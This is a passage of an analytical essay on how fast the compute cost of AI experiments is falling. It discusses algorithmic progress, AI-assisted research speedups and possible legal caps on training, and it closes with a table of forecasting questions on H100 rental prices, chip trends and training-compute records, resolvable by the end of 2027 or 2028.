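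A new architecture that cut the compute for an experiment tenfold would make the experiment affordable 2.5 years sooner at the GPT-2 rate. Byrnes expects that a future kind of AI will need very little compute to train. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, criticised Cotra's method partly because a new approach might make its calculations irrelevant, but according to Astral Codex Ten, no shift that large has happened so far.

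Researchers who study Transformers themselves wouldn't benefit, and if companies abandoned Transformers, fewer people would care about their results.

#### AI that improves AI

If AI systems take over more of the research, algorithmic progress could speed up. The formula would then underestimate progress, because it uses a constant rate. If costs fell 2.5-fold in the first year, 3-fold in the second, 3.7-fold in the third and 4.9-fold in the fourth, the cost of the $1 million experiment would fall to $10,000 in 3.8 years instead of five.

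Progress would accelerate if doubling the total research effort more than doubled the efficiency of the software, because each improvement would then make the next one come faster. With lower returns to research, this feedback would fade. Epoch AI reports estimates on both sides of this threshold. Even if progress accelerates, gains that appear only in large training runs would do little for a small experiment.

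#### Legal limits on training

A law that capped the size of training runs would barely affect academic work. At $3 per H100-hour and 40 percent utilisation, $10,000 buys about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, so a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would be 2,000 times higher. The cap could even help groups that want to keep pace with the frontier, because the largest runs would stop growing. A run at one percent of the cap would cost about $210,000 today, and the chip trend alone would reduce that to $10,000 in under eight years.

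Governments could restrict the production of advanced AI chips fairly easily, because only a few factories can make them, and the shortage would raise the price of renting chips for everyone. Rules against releasing open models could also hurt small groups, since many of the cheapest experiments start from a model that a company has already trained.

### Questions that a public record could settle

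Each question below has a deadline, a threshold and a public record that would show the answer. The last column gives the expected result if current trends continue.

| Question | Deadline | Record | Expected on trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the H100 rent for $2.00 an hour or less on any day? | 31 December 2027 | Silicon Data's H100 index | About $2.00 |
| Will the listed growth in chip performance per dollar be at least 1.40-fold a year? | 31 December 2027 | Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard | 1.49-fold |
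| Will a model match GPT-2 after 0.8 hours or less on eight H100s? | 31 December 2027 | nanochat's leaderboard | About 0.7 hours |
| Will the training compute listed for any model reach 10²⁸ FLOP? | 31 December 2027 | Epoch AI's database of models | Almost 3 × 10²⁸ |
| Will a university-led paper pretrain two versions of a model with at least 6 billion parameters, using three seeds for each? | 31 December 2028 | Proceedings of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the main machine-learning conferences | About $24,000 of compute |

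The rental question is close to an even bet if rents follow the chip trend from their November level of $3.08. Its wording can follow a bet that traders have already used, listed by the prediction-market tracker Struct, on whether the same index would touch $1.50 between 2 February and 30 April 2026. Under that bet's rules, each day's value became final once Silicon Data had published the next day's. If that index disappeared, the question could use SemiAnalysis's H100 index instead, though its prices run higher.

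No market yet provides a reliable price for renting an H100 at the end of 2027. Futures would provide one, but The Information's *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* reports that CME Group would not have regulatory approval in time for its planned October launch. Prediction markets cover shorter periods, and Armani warns that they are too small for large companies to hedge their compute costs.

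The older forecasts for chip performance are pessimistic, with yearly improvement below the threshold of 1.40-fold. Cotra's halving time of 2.5 years means 1.32-fold a year, and the superforecasters' 4.1 years means 1.18-fold. But both forecasts cover decades, so a few years of faster improvement wouldn't prove them wrong.

The GPT-2 question tests whether the best-known case can still improve. The estimate of 0.7 hours assumes that training time keeps falling by a factor of 1.57 a year from the record of 1.65 hours set in March 2026. Nobody had beaten that record by late June, and the easy improvements may be gone.

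Metaculus forecasters have tried to predict the growth of the largest training runs in *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training*. For one date that has passed, their median was 17,000 petaFLOP/s-days, fairly close to the actual 13,500. For the date still open, the median is 72 million, or about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The middle half of the forecast runs from 6 × 10²⁶ to almost 10²⁹ FLOP, a range of more than 150-fold. If no run above 10²⁸ FLOP is known by then, the result will be hard to interpret, because companies might have passed that level without publishing enough for anyone to estimate it.

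The conference question is the closest test of whether expensive experiments are becoming routine. At 20 tokens per parameter, the six runs would cost about $55,000 today and $24,000 by the end of 2028 if rents follow the chip trend. If the price falls that far and no such paper appears, something other than the cost of compute is probably keeping these experiments rare.
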